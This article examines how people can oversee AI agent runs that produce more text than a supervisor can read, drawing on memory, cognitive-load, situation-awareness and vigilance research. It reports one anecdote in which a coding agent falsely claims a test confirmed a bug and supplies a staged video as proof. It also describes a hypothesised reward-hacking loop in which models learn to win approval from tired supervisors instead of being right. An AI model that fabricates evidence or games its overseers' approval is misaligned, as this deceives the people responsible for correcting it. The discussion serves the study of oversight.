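# Human oversight of AI processes too large for a person to hold in mind

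## AI processes that produce more than their supervisor can read

Human oversight of AI means that a person directs an AI system, checks what it does, and can correct or stop it. A person using a chatbot can read each answer and decide whether to use it. But in much AI work now, models write software, analyse data and process contracts for hours or days at a stretch, often in teams that work in parallel, while one person remains responsible for the result. Such a process can produce more text in a week than that person could read in two months.

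Decades ago, before language models, engineers and psychologists studying autopilots and control rooms asked what a person could still know, decide and change in such a process. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) describes one strand of that research, cognitive systems engineering, which emerged in the early 1980s as computers took over more of the control of safety-critical systems. According to Hochstein, its main idea is that new automation changes the kind of work people do rather than simply reducing it. With AI agents, the new work is largely reading and judging, and people don't read much faster than they did in 1980.

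### The parts of a run

An agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over many steps by using tools, for example to run code or edit files. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges its customers twice, and a programmer asks an agent to find the cause and fix it. The agent searches the shop's code for the part that handles payments, opens a few files, runs the tests, adds a line that logs every charge, and runs the tests again. In each step, the model writes some reasoning and a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries out the request, and the result goes back to the model as text for the next step. Everything from the programmer's request to the finished repair is one run, and the programmer, who is responsible for the result, is its supervisor.

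The trace is the full record of the run's reasoning, tool calls, results and messages. It grows quickly because a single round of tests can add thousands of lines. Engineers measure its length in tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write.

For larger jobs, an agent starts other agents, called subagents, and gives each of them part of the task. In the shop, the first agent might have one subagent search the server logs for double charges and another try to reproduce the fault on a test copy of the site. Both report to the first agent, so the programmer may see only its summary of their summaries.

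A branch is one of several lines of work that a run pursues in parallel or as alternatives. For example, the double charge might have two plausible repairs. One is to lock the order while a payment is under way, and the other is to attach a unique number to each payment so that the payment company ignores repeats. The agents can build and test both, then keep one.

Runs have grown quickly. In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, took about 20 actions before it needed input from the company's own engineers, up from about 10 six months earlier (Anthropic, 2025). By November 2026, programmers were discussing how to organise agents like a company. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) contains notes from a talk on Intent, an open-source system for coordinating many agents. Intent represents the work as a graph of tasks, some of which block or conflict with others.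 Specialist agents take different roles, and all of them can read and edit a specification stored outside any one agent's memory. An agent that has run for a long time can pass its knowledge to a new one and retire. A supervisor therefore can't count on any single agent for a full account of the run, since the agent that made a decision may no longer be running.

Much of the activity also takes place between agents, with no person involved. SoluTerminal, a small software vendor, reviewed its Claude spending for the first week of November and found that 57% went on turns started by another agent's message and about 20% on turns started by people (SoluTerminal, 2026, *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other*). The median agent-started turn drew on about 500,000 tokens of accumulated text. One week at one firm is thin evidence about anyone else, but it gives an idea of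 how much material can lie behind a single message.

### State, evidence and branches

An AI run can produce more state, evidence or branches than its supervisor can follow. These are different problems, and easing one can make another worse.

The state of a project is what is true of it now. A programmer who comes back from lunch wants to know whether the shop still charges people twice, which files the agents have changed, and what remains to be done. The answer may be short, but it is scattered through a record that also contains everything that is no longer true. *Bulldozers in the Forest* (paddo, 2026) describes a software project on which agents wrote directly to the project tracker, and everyone involved, including an outside vendor, could read it. The tracker grew to hold hundreds of tickets and thousands of discussion threads. Dozens of tickets were cancelled or were duplicates,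 and dozens more carried notes about what they had replaced or what had replaced them. By paddo's account, everything in the tracker was honest, but nobody could work out from it whether the project was on track.

Evidence is what supports a statement about the state. "The double charge no longer occurs" might rest on a test that reproduced the original fault, or on a test that would have passed anyway, and a one-line report doesn't show which. A more detailed report doesn't always help. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, a programmer describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which change to a program had introduced a bug. After several plainly wrong answers, the agent named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. The programmer asked for a video, and the agent supplied one in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. Only by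 trying to reproduce the bug by hand did the programmer discover that the video showed an artificial browser environment, built to display the failure. This is one anecdote about a 2025 model, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show why asking the agent for more material can't always settle a doubt.

A researcher in Anthropic's 2025 study described running many copies of Claude at once on different approaches to a problem, and liked the extra breadth. But this branching makes the outcome harder to judge, because the supervisor has to compare the chosen approach with others that the agents tried or could have tried. Two repairs for a payment fault are easy to compare, but ten either-or decisions in a row allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different routes, and twenty allow more than a million. The trace contains only the routes that the agents took. If an agent dropped the better repair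 in the second hour because it misread an error message, the final report may not mention that repair.

A short summary makes the state of an AI process easier to grasp by leaving out evidence. Including the evidence makes the summary long again, and each additional branch of the process adds its own state and evidence.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

A company can measure, at least roughly, how far the output of its agents exceeds the attention of the people in charge. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) did so for Anthropic in October 2026, in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. According to a Korean summary, 박정환's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), they drew on employment records, logs of AI use, output measures for particular jobs, surveys, calendars, Slack messaging patterns, hiring scorecards and interviews with 17 employees.

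Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, interactive agents, meaning those in sessions that an employee started and directed, worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. The figure excludes agents that ran entirely on their own, as 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news account, points out. The researchers calculated employee hours by multiplying headcount by 40 hours a week. They added up agent hours across all subagents, so five subagents working side by side for an hour count as five hours, and they left out any wait longer than 30 minutes. A ratio of six to one means 240 agent-hours a week for each employee. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, as 박정환 notes, which means 760 agent-hours a week for each employee, or between four and five agents working day and night. The ratio counts hours whether or not anyone had a use for the output, so it does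 not measure fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep usefully at work.

The same agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for *Fortune* in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. The 80% is weaker support for this than it looks because, as Neely (2026) objects in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, elapsed time includes the hours when a person has gone home for the night. Someone who works 40 of the 168 hours in a week is away for 76% of the week. If a session stayed open all week and the agent had nothing to do in its supervisor's absence, the agent would spend close to 80% of the time waiting even if the supervisor answered every question at once. Hochstein adds that the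 study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

Employees responded by spending more of their sessions on managing agents. Wilmers and colleagues call this meta-work, and it includes writing standing instructions, planning runs that involve several agents, building dashboards to monitor them, and setting one agent to review another. An automatic classifier judged which of 2,000 sampled one-line chat summaries described such work. The share rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29%. The classifier counted sessions, which can last a minute or an afternoon, so these figures don't measure working time. Some press accounts reported them as a share of working time, including Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026), which relays a *Guardian*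 article.

### The reading arithmetic

The study's clearest evidence of overload is an estimate of how long employees would need to read what their agents write. Wilmers and colleagues assumed that a token equals 0.75 words and that a person reads 250 words a minute. At that rate, a person could read 15,000 words, or 20,000 tokens, in an hour, and 800,000 tokens in a 40-hour week spent only reading.

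Hochstein gives the study's estimates of how many hours it would take each of four groups of staff to read one week of agent output. The word and token counts below follow from the two assumptions.

| Staff | Hours of reading | Words | Tokens | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 180,000 | 240,000 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 390,000 | 520,000 | 65% |
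| Finance and accounting | 43 | 645,000 | 860,000 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 6,360,000 | 8,480,000 | 1,060% |

An engineer or researcher would need 424 hours, or more than ten working weeks, to read one week's output of about 8.5 million tokens. That is two and a half times as long as a calendar week, so they couldn't keep up even without sleeping. Marketing and legal staff could read all of theirs. A marketer would have 28 hours of the working week left, while a lawyer would spend almost two-thirds of the week reading and have to give up most other work.

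These estimates are rough, too low in some ways and too high in others. People read code and legal clauses more slowly than 250 words a minute if they want to understand them, and checking a claim takes longer than reading it. The count also covers only what the model writes, not the files and test results that the agents take in, although these are part of the trace and often contain the evidence. At the same speed, the 500,000 tokens behind SoluTerminal's median agent-started turn would take 25 hours to read. However, much of what agents write is repetition or working notes that nobody needs. If that were true of nine-tenths of the engineers' material, the remaining tenth would still take 42 hours to read, and someone would first have to decide which tenth it was.

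A sceptic might answer that companies function even though managers have never read everything their staff produce. Some of the study's results support this view. Wilmers and colleagues compared code written by agents with code the same person had written by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. According to 박정환, the two did not differ in how often engineers deleted or reversed them. This is reassuring about ordinary faults, but less so about faults that nobody notices, because engineers reverse a change only after someone has found a problem with it, and the test for deletions looked only 90 days ahead. Managers of people can also rely on things that carry over poorly to agents, such as a colleague's reputation and the colleague still being there next month to explain a decision.

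It is unclear how far the findings apply outside Anthropic, a single company that builds the agents it studied and that tripled in size within a year. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers quoted in the *Guardian* questioned the motives behind the report and its framing ahead of an expected stock listing. The study followed 192 engineers who had adopted agents and 74 who had not, and it found that output rose after adoption. But employees chose when to adopt agents, and Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study's warning that "tool adoption is not random". An engineer may start using agents at the start of a project that would have produced a lot of code anyway. This weakens the claim that agents caused the extra output, but it hardly affects the reading estimate, which needs only a count of tokens. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews with people at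 58 companies that use Claude. They said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it, so the change in people's work is not unique to Anthropic, though interviews can't show whether the reading load elsewhere is comparable.

### Interface, cognition and control

A person supervising a run that nobody can read in full faces three problems. The interface problem is deciding what to show the supervisor from a trace that may be millions of tokens long. The cognition problem is what the supervisor can understand of it, since a person can keep only a few things in mind at once. The control problem is what the supervisor can still change while the agents keep working, since some of their actions may already be hard to undo.

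## What a person can hold in mind

Working memory holds the few items a person can keep active and work on at once. The programmer whose shop charges customers twice uses it when they read that an agent has moved the payment check to another file and remember this while looking for the code that calls the check. Long-term memory holds what they learned earlier, such as the programming language and the layout of the shop's code. It has no comparable limit, but they can think only with the small part of it that they have brought back into working memory.

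### Seven items or four

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller reviewed experiments in which people repeated a list straight after hearing it, and put their span at about seven items. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed the later evidence and put it at about four. Cowan notes that Miller meant seven as a rough estimate and cared more about how people stretch the span by grouping details into chunks, which they have learned to treat as single items. The letters FBICBSIBMIRS are twelve items to someone who sees no pattern in them, and four to someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS.

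The figure therefore depends on whether an experiment lets people group items. Cowan's estimate of three to five chunks comes from tests that prevent grouping, for example by showing a large array too briefly for anyone to rehearse it. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments in which Cowan and a co-author compared lists of single words with lists of word pairs that people had already learned. People who could not silently rehearse the words recalled about three chunks from either kind of list, so a learned pair took up no more room than a single word.

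Capacity also depends on the material. According to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, people can recall around eight digits or nearly six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes. Psychologists also disagree about what limits capacity. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* contrasts a "slots" theory, in which an item beyond the limit is lost, with a "resource" theory, in which people can hold many items but each one less precisely. A supervisor following too many branches would forget some of them on the first theory and remember all of them vaguely on the second. "About four" is a fair summary of one kind of test, but a poor guide to how much a person can know about a project.

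### What chess players remember

The classic evidence on chunks comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed three players positions from the middle of real games, each with 24 to 26 pieces, for five seconds and asked them to rebuild each position from memory. On the first attempt, a master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a strong amateur about eight and a beginner about four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner did on real positions.

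So the master did not simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon identified chunks by timing the gaps between pieces as the players put them down, and counted a pause of more than two seconds as the start of a new chunk. The master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were familiar patterns: pawn chains, the usual defensive set-up around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

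The master recalled 7.7 chunks per position and the beginner 5.3 (these counts include pieces on wrong squares). If everyone has the same number of places in working memory, the master should have recalled larger chunks but no more of them. Chase and Simon suggest that the master may have organised chunks into larger structures, or may have used general knowledge of chess to work out where some pieces ought to be. The experiment tested only three players, though it did replicate earlier work by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. However, the Chessprogramming Wiki notes that later research found masters do slightly better than weaker players on random boards as well.

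Learning a chunk takes practice. People can usually repeat a string of about nine ones and zeros. In 1954 the psychologist Sidney Smith reported an experiment in which he taught volunteers to convert short groups of these digits into ordinary numbers, so that 101 becomes 5. After five or ten minutes of study they could repeat longer strings, but not as long as the conversion should have allowed, apparently because they lost the next group while converting the last one. Smith then drilled himself until the conversion was nearly automatic, and could repeat about 40 digits.

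### Ten separate edits and four connected ones

How hard a task is to understand depends less on the number of items in it than on how many a person must consider together to understand any of them. Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller began to develop in the 1980s, calls this element interactivity. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* (Chen, Paas and Sweller, 2023) uses it to measure complexity. A student can learn that Na stands for sodium without thinking about chlorine. But to follow the solution of 3x = 9, a beginner has to relate 15 symbols across three lines, while someone who knows algebra sees one routine step.

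Intrinsic load comes from the material itself, and extraneous load comes from poor presentation. *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* explains that the two add up. A badly presented report therefore leaves the reader less mental capacity for a difficult subject. Some authors add a third type, germane load, for the effort that goes into learning, but others regard it as intrinsic load under another name.

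Suppose an agent makes ten edits to the shop's website, each in a different file. One corrects a spelling mistake on the returns page, another replaces an old phone number, and the rest are similar. Whether one edit is right doesn't depend on the others, so the programmer can judge each one and forget it before going on to the next.

Now suppose the agent makes only four edits, to stop the double charge:

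1. The checkout page creates a unique number when a customer presses "Pay".
2. The order record stores that number.
3. The payment code sends a number with every charge, so that the payment company can ignore repeats.
4. The retry code charges the customer again if the first attempt gets no answer.

Each of these edits looks sensible alone. But if the retry code creates a new number instead of reusing the stored one, the payment company receives two numbers, treats them as two purchases and takes the money twice. To notice this, the programmer has to think at the same time about where the number comes from, where the shop keeps it, what the payment code sends and what happens on a retry. The programmer can judge the ten website edits one at a time, but has to judge the four payment edits together, because any of the six pairs could conflict. A fifth connected edit would raise the number of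 pairs to ten.

Programmers who have built payment systems may find this easy, because they know the arrangement as an idempotency key, one number per purchase that every attempt reuses, and can treat it as a single chunk. They would probably open the retry code first. The way the agent presents its changes also matters. If it lists them alphabetically by file name, among 300 lines of reformatting, the programmer has to find the four edits before thinking about them. Listing them in the order a payment passes through the code would remove that extraneous load, though the four edits would still depend on one another.

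This is an extrapolation from research on students. Element interactivity is also hard to measure in advance because it depends on what the person already knows, which Chen and colleagues say can only be estimated, from a teacher's judgement or a test. But programmers who run several agents at once already act as if the distinction matters. Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers at Microsoft for *ParallelPilot* (2026), and 11 of them divided code and tasks so that agents would not touch each other's work. One had found that reconciling agents' overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have.

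Choosing between alternatives also raises interactivity, because a person has to compare each one with the others. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) describes the overload of AI-assisted programming as more small decisions per task, frequent switching between prompting and reviewing, and long comparison of options that may all look correct. An agent that offers three repairs and asks the programmer to pick one saves typing, but comparing three repairs is harder than reviewing one.

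### Coming back to a task

People easily lose what they are holding in working memory when their attention moves. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick tested how short an interruption can be and still disrupt a person's work. They taught 300 students a cycle of seven steps, one for each letter of the word UNRAVEL. At U, for instance, the student decided whether a character was underlined or italic, and at R whether it was red or yellow. Nothing on the screen showed which step came next, so the students had to remember their place.

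About every six steps, a box appeared and the student typed a few characters into it. Typing four characters took 4.4 seconds on average and tripled the rate at which students then did the wrong step. Typing two letters took 2.8 seconds, about as long as one step of the main task, and doubled that rate. The interruptions made students lose their place but did not make them careless in general, since those who did the right step chose the right answer as often as before. A sheet beside the computer listed the rules for all seven steps, but it did not show which step the student had reached.

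Real programming tasks take much longer to resume. Parnin and Rugaber, in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions by 85 programmers, mostly from 2005, counting a new session after any break of 15 minutes or more. In sessions where the programmer edited code, the first edit came within a minute only 10% of the time, and took more than half an hour about 30% of the time. The interruption did not cause all of that delay, since a programmer may spend some of it finding a bug or planning the next change. But the programmers usually looked at several other places in the code before they changed anything, which suggests that they were rebuilding what they had known before the break.

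Someone who supervises three agents switches between them all day. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers, one of whom returned to the first agent's window and could not remember what they had told it to do. Seven of the 14 kept text files of decisions and results for each task, partly for themselves and partly to give to the next agent.

*Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (DeLine and Parnin, 2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they leaned heavily on notes to resume interrupted work. In a laboratory experiment, programmers given an automatic record of what they had been doing, either as a summary or in chronological order, completed their tasks at twice the rate of those with only their own notes. An agent's trace is also an automatic record, but it shows what the agent did, not what the supervisor had understood or was about to check when they left.

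### What a workload questionnaire measures

Researchers often measure how hard a task feels with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. After a task, a person rates six factors from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how poorly they think they performed, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also compare the factors in all 15 possible pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they choose a factor becomes its weight.

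A programmer who has just reviewed the four payment edits might answer like this:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Poor performance | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Effort | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Frustration | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The weighted score is 830 divided by 15, or about 55. Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average, which here is 35. Desk work needs almost no physical effort, which lowers the plain average and makes a mentally exhausting review look mild.

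Either score describes how the whole task felt in retrospect. It doesn't show when the programmer was overloaded, whether the load came from the code or from a confusing report, or whether they understood the repair. Someone who approves all four edits without reading them could truthfully report a low workload. The performance rating doesn't solve this, because reviewers rate themselves, and one who missed the fault in the retry code has no reason to give a poor rating.

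Overall ratings can also hide which parts of the work are hard. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 101 of the 203 respondents both said this and rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Both answers can be true because an agent can save a developer a day of typing and still leave an hour of difficult checking. A developer asked only about overall workload would report just the improvement.

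### Does a limit of four rule out oversight?

A person may be able to oversee an AI run containing thousands of items, even though people can hold only about four in mind at once. The limit applies to chunks, and a chunk can be very large. "The payment system" is one chunk to a programmer who knows it well, and they can recall its details when needed. A person also doesn't have to consider everything at once. Ten thousand spelling corrections would take far too long to read, but they would put hardly any strain on working memory.

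People also keep much of what they need outside their heads. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation and aviation, argued that remembering and calculating are often done by a system of people and tools, and called this distributed cognition. His best-known example is an airliner's cockpit. As Long and colleagues summarise it, pilots keep track of altitude, speed and communications with the help of instruments, ground control and shared procedures. Before landing, the crew work out the speeds at which they will have to extend the wing flaps, and set small markers at those speeds around the rim of the speed dial. A pilot can then compare the needle with a marker instead of remembering a number.

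Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people can also reduce the load of interacting elements by putting some of them on paper. If the programmer draws the four payment edits as boxes, with arrows for the unique number, the drawing will show that no arrow runs from the order record to the faulty retry.

But notes help only if they are accurate and someone reads them. The project tracker that paddo described was a large external memory, and nobody could tell from it whether the project was on track. People can also read notes instead of checking the work they describe. One developer told Long and colleagues, "I read quite a bit of markdown files... I'm not looking at code." If an agent wrote those files, they contain what the agent reported, including its mistakes.

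A narrower version of the argument holds up. People have to learn chunks, and a new run may contain few that they already know. Programmers who write a system themselves learn its structure as they go, while those who delegate the writing have to learn it afterwards, from reports or by reading the code. This is an inference from experiments on chess and digits, and it may apply only partly, since language models learned from code that people wrote and much of what they produce follows familiar patterns. Single functions are often easy to recognise, but how they fit together and why the agents chose that arrangement are more likely to be unfamiliar. The chess master had similar difficulty with real positions that looked "unreasonable", or that Chase and Simon had taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces.

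Familiar patterns can also mislead experts. When the master could no longer recall where a piece had stood, he seemed to put it where it would normally go, and these guesses were often wrong. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 39% of developers said they often got plausible but incorrect output from agents. If a payment repair follows the standard pattern in three files but departs from it in the fourth, an experienced programmer could likewise miss the departure because they already know what the fourth file ought to contain.

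## Knowing what a process is doing, and how that knowledge is lost

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. The engineer Mica Endsley, who developed the standard account of it, treats attention and working memory as critical limits on situation awareness in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). Anything that strains them therefore also makes it harder for a supervisor to know what a run is doing.

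Suppose a team of agents spends two days moving the online shop's subscriptions to a new payment company. On the second morning, the programmer sees that the agents have copied 9,000 of the 12,000 subscriptions and that a test of the copied prices failed overnight. Seeing this is perception, the first of Endsley's three levels. The second, comprehension, is knowing why these facts matter. The old company stored prices with tax included and the new one adds tax itself, so customers whose subscriptions were copied will pay tax twice. The third, projection, is foreseeing that the new company will collect its first payments at midnight and overcharge 9,000 people unless someone corrects the prices or postpones the switch.

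A status page can help with perception, but comprehension and projection depend on knowing about tax and payment dates, which the trace may not mention. Comprehension and projection also take time. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mostly about industrial plant operators, notes that they might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They then kept in mind mostly predictions and decisions they could use later, not raw readings.

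A supervisor with no situation awareness, who knows nothing about what the agents are doing, can still trust them to do good work, and may be right. When that trust has no good basis, aviation specialists call it complacency. MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021) gives the definition used by a US flight safety reporting system: self-satisfaction that may make people less watchful because of "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A complacent programmer doesn't open the failed price test, while one with automation bias opens it but accepts the agent's wrong explanation that the test is out of date.

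A high workload rating doesn't prove awareness either, because someone can work hard at watching and still miss what matters. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a research review concerned with tank crews, reports that people rate watching for rare faults as more demanding on the NASA-TLX than mental arithmetic, even though it looks restful.

Access to logs lets a supervisor find out what a process is doing, but doesn't ensure that they will. An old way to keep operators attentive was to make them write down the readings, but Bainbridge objects that people can copy a number without taking it in. When an agent writes the log, the supervisor doesn't have to write anything down.

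### Out of the loop

People are out of the loop when a machine has been doing their work and they can no longer take over quickly or well. Endsley and Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that reaches decisions by applying rules. Levels of automation range from a person deciding everything, through a machine that makes suggestions, to a machine that decides and acts alone, and they compared how people performed with more or less control.

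When the expert system in this experiment failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions, a delay that matters most when a process can't wait. How much awareness they lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept. Lost skill, inattention, complacency and poorer feedback from the machine can all contribute to the out-of-the-loop problem, but Endsley and Kiris judged that the most likely cause of the lower awareness was the shift from active to passive processing. A programmer has to think about tax to work out why the price test failed, but not to read "test repaired" in a summary.

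Better automation may make the problem worse. Endsley's later review, *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less aware its operators are of the situation and the less likely they are to be able to take over. More reliable agents can still do less damage overall. If failures become ten times rarer and each one does three times as much damage because nobody is ready for it, the total damage falls by 70%. But the damage then comes in a few large failures, which supervisors have little practice in handling.

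### Bainbridge's ironies

Twelve years before that experiment, Bainbridge had argued that automation can make the operator's job harder. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave people the rest, often including whatever happens in abnormal conditions.
2. People keep skills by using them. Without practice their control becomes clumsy, and they find it harder to recall what they once knew.
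3. People know the current state of a process largely because they have been controlling it.
4. Automation takes away both the practice and the control.
5. When an operator does have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than usual.

Automation therefore leaves the operator with "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone already running the process. Bainbridge adds that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

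These premises don't always hold for AI agents. Pilots can't switch off an aircraft in flight while they think, but a programmer can often stop the agents and spend an afternoon finding out what happened. Bainbridge allows for this, and recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. But stopping the agents doesn't stop the payments once the new company has begun to collect them.

A programmer can also hand the problem to another agent, which a plant operator in 1983 could not do, so the programmer has less need to write code quickly. However, the programmer still has to describe what is wrong and recognise a good repair, and Bainbridge's point about unused knowledge applies to both skills.

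The effect of lost practice may take a generation to appear. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have. Programmers who learned by writing code are like those former manual operators, so supervising agents may look easier now than it will be for people who have always delegated.

### Watching for rare events

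During the Second World War, British radar observers searching for submarines missed more of them the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Vigilance*, Judi See's 2014 review for Sandia National Laboratories, describes his experiment. People watched a blank clock face on which a pointer moved 0.3 inches every second. In about a dozen of more than a thousand moves, the pointer made a double jump of 0.6 inches, and they had to press a key.

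*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, at least half of it occurred within the first 15 minutes.

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes several ways Mackworth also tried to prevent it. A 30-minute break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. People who also had to listen for a telephone did worse overall, but improved sharply when a call after an hour encouraged them to try harder. Others watched a second display of an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone, where they were to expect more signals. This made no difference, so telling people when to expect signals was not enough to keep them alert.

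Psychologists still dispute what declines. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell faults from non-faults, called sensitivity, from their willingness to raise an alarm. It calculates sensitivity as:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a reviewer flags 85% of faulty changes and 5% of sound ones in the morning, which gives a d′ of 2.68. In the afternoon the reviewer flags only 75% of the faulty changes. If false alarms have also fallen, to 2.2%, then d′ is still 2.68, and the reviewer can distinguish faulty changes from sound ones as well as before but wants more evidence before objecting. If false alarms are still at 5%, d′ has dropped to 2.32, and the reviewer has become worse at distinguishing faulty changes from sound ones.

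*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of research, describes two of the first experiments to apply this theory, both from 1963. Researchers concluded from one that people became more cautious and from the other that they became less sensitive. It is hard to tell which explanation is right because false alarms are so rare in many experiments. A third possibility is that people stop looking for a while, which reduces both hits and false alarms. Each explanation suggests a different remedy. Encouraging reviewers to flag more changes might help if they are overcautious, but it would do little if they have stopped reading.

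Critics also question whether the clock test says much about real work. Laboratory tasks traditionally used faint, brief signals on plain backgrounds, much like the radar of the 1940s. See thinks that the findings largely carry over to modern work, but the field studies in the same review are less uniform than that suggests:

| People studied | Task | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Air-defence operators | Identifying aircraft on a live display with simulated tracks added | Worse with time only on the midnight shift |
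| 42 CCTV operators | Watching 90 minutes of video from diamond-processing plants | About 23% lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60% in the second and 50% in the third |
| 30 ship's officers | Four-hour watches in a bridge simulator | Slower reactions at the end of each watch, on a separate attention test |

*Vigilance and Target Detection* describes some older experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in their detection rate. They still missed signals, so a stable rate does not show that detection was good.

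Reading a trace differs from all of these tasks. The text stays on the screen, the supervisor can go back to it, and a fault is more likely to be a bad inference than a brief flash, so the half-hour limit may not apply. Two other laboratory results seem more relevant. People detect fewer signals when the signals are rarer, and when the routine events around them come faster. Faults become rarer as agents become more reliable, and routine messages come faster as agents are added. Experiments on traces would need to test whether people miss more faults in them for the same reasons.

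### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while guarding against the agent's mistakes. Repeated requests for permission lead to approval fatigue. As people do less of the thinking, they lose the skill and awareness needed to notice a mistake.

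This is a position paper with no new data, and the research it cites supports some of these steps better than others. There is good reason to think people take shortcuts when they check AI output. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. In another study, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

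The case for lasting skill loss is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite work on "deskilling" and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but they give no sample sizes or effect sizes. Less brain activity during a task could mean only that the person is doing less of it. To demonstrate lost skill, researchers would have to test how well people perform without AI before and after months of using it, and compare them with similar people who had not used it.

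Even that result would be about people who delegate work, and would not show that overseeing the work does harm. Someone who questions an agent's reasoning all day might lose less skill than someone who accepts it, and might even learn something. The evidence that heavy use of AI can weaken oversight is therefore stronger than the evidence for the paper's slogan.

Mitchell and colleagues also infer a feedback loop. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems partly by whether users approve of the results. If a tired supervisor approves a plan because it reads smoothly, training may favour plans that read smoothly over plans that are right. This would be reward hacking, because the system would learn to exploit the supervisor's approval. They call the loop "potential" and do not report having observed it. They also note that developers are moving towards training on feedback from AI models.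 That gives people less chance to correct a system, but fewer of their careless approvals enter the training data.

### Friction, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues propose some remedies that deliberately slow the supervisor down. Supervisors would record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation can't influence it. The software might also prompt them, at an important decision, to say what evidence would change their mind. Other remedies change how the work is organised. People could rotate between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI, and share long runs in shifts. They would also regularly practise the underlying work without AI, much as Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators control the process by hand for part of each shift.

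Breaks have the most direct experimental support. Besides Mackworth's result, *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. But that experiment used a watching task, and a programmer comparing four connected payment edits might lose their place during a 30-second break.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. This may help, because in laboratory studies people who first practise with frequent signals detect more of them even when they become rare. But Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling supervisors that some errors are deliberate might avoid this, although they would then also know that they are being watched. Mitchell and colleagues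 acknowledge that measuring a supervisor's attention is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being useful once it becomes a target.

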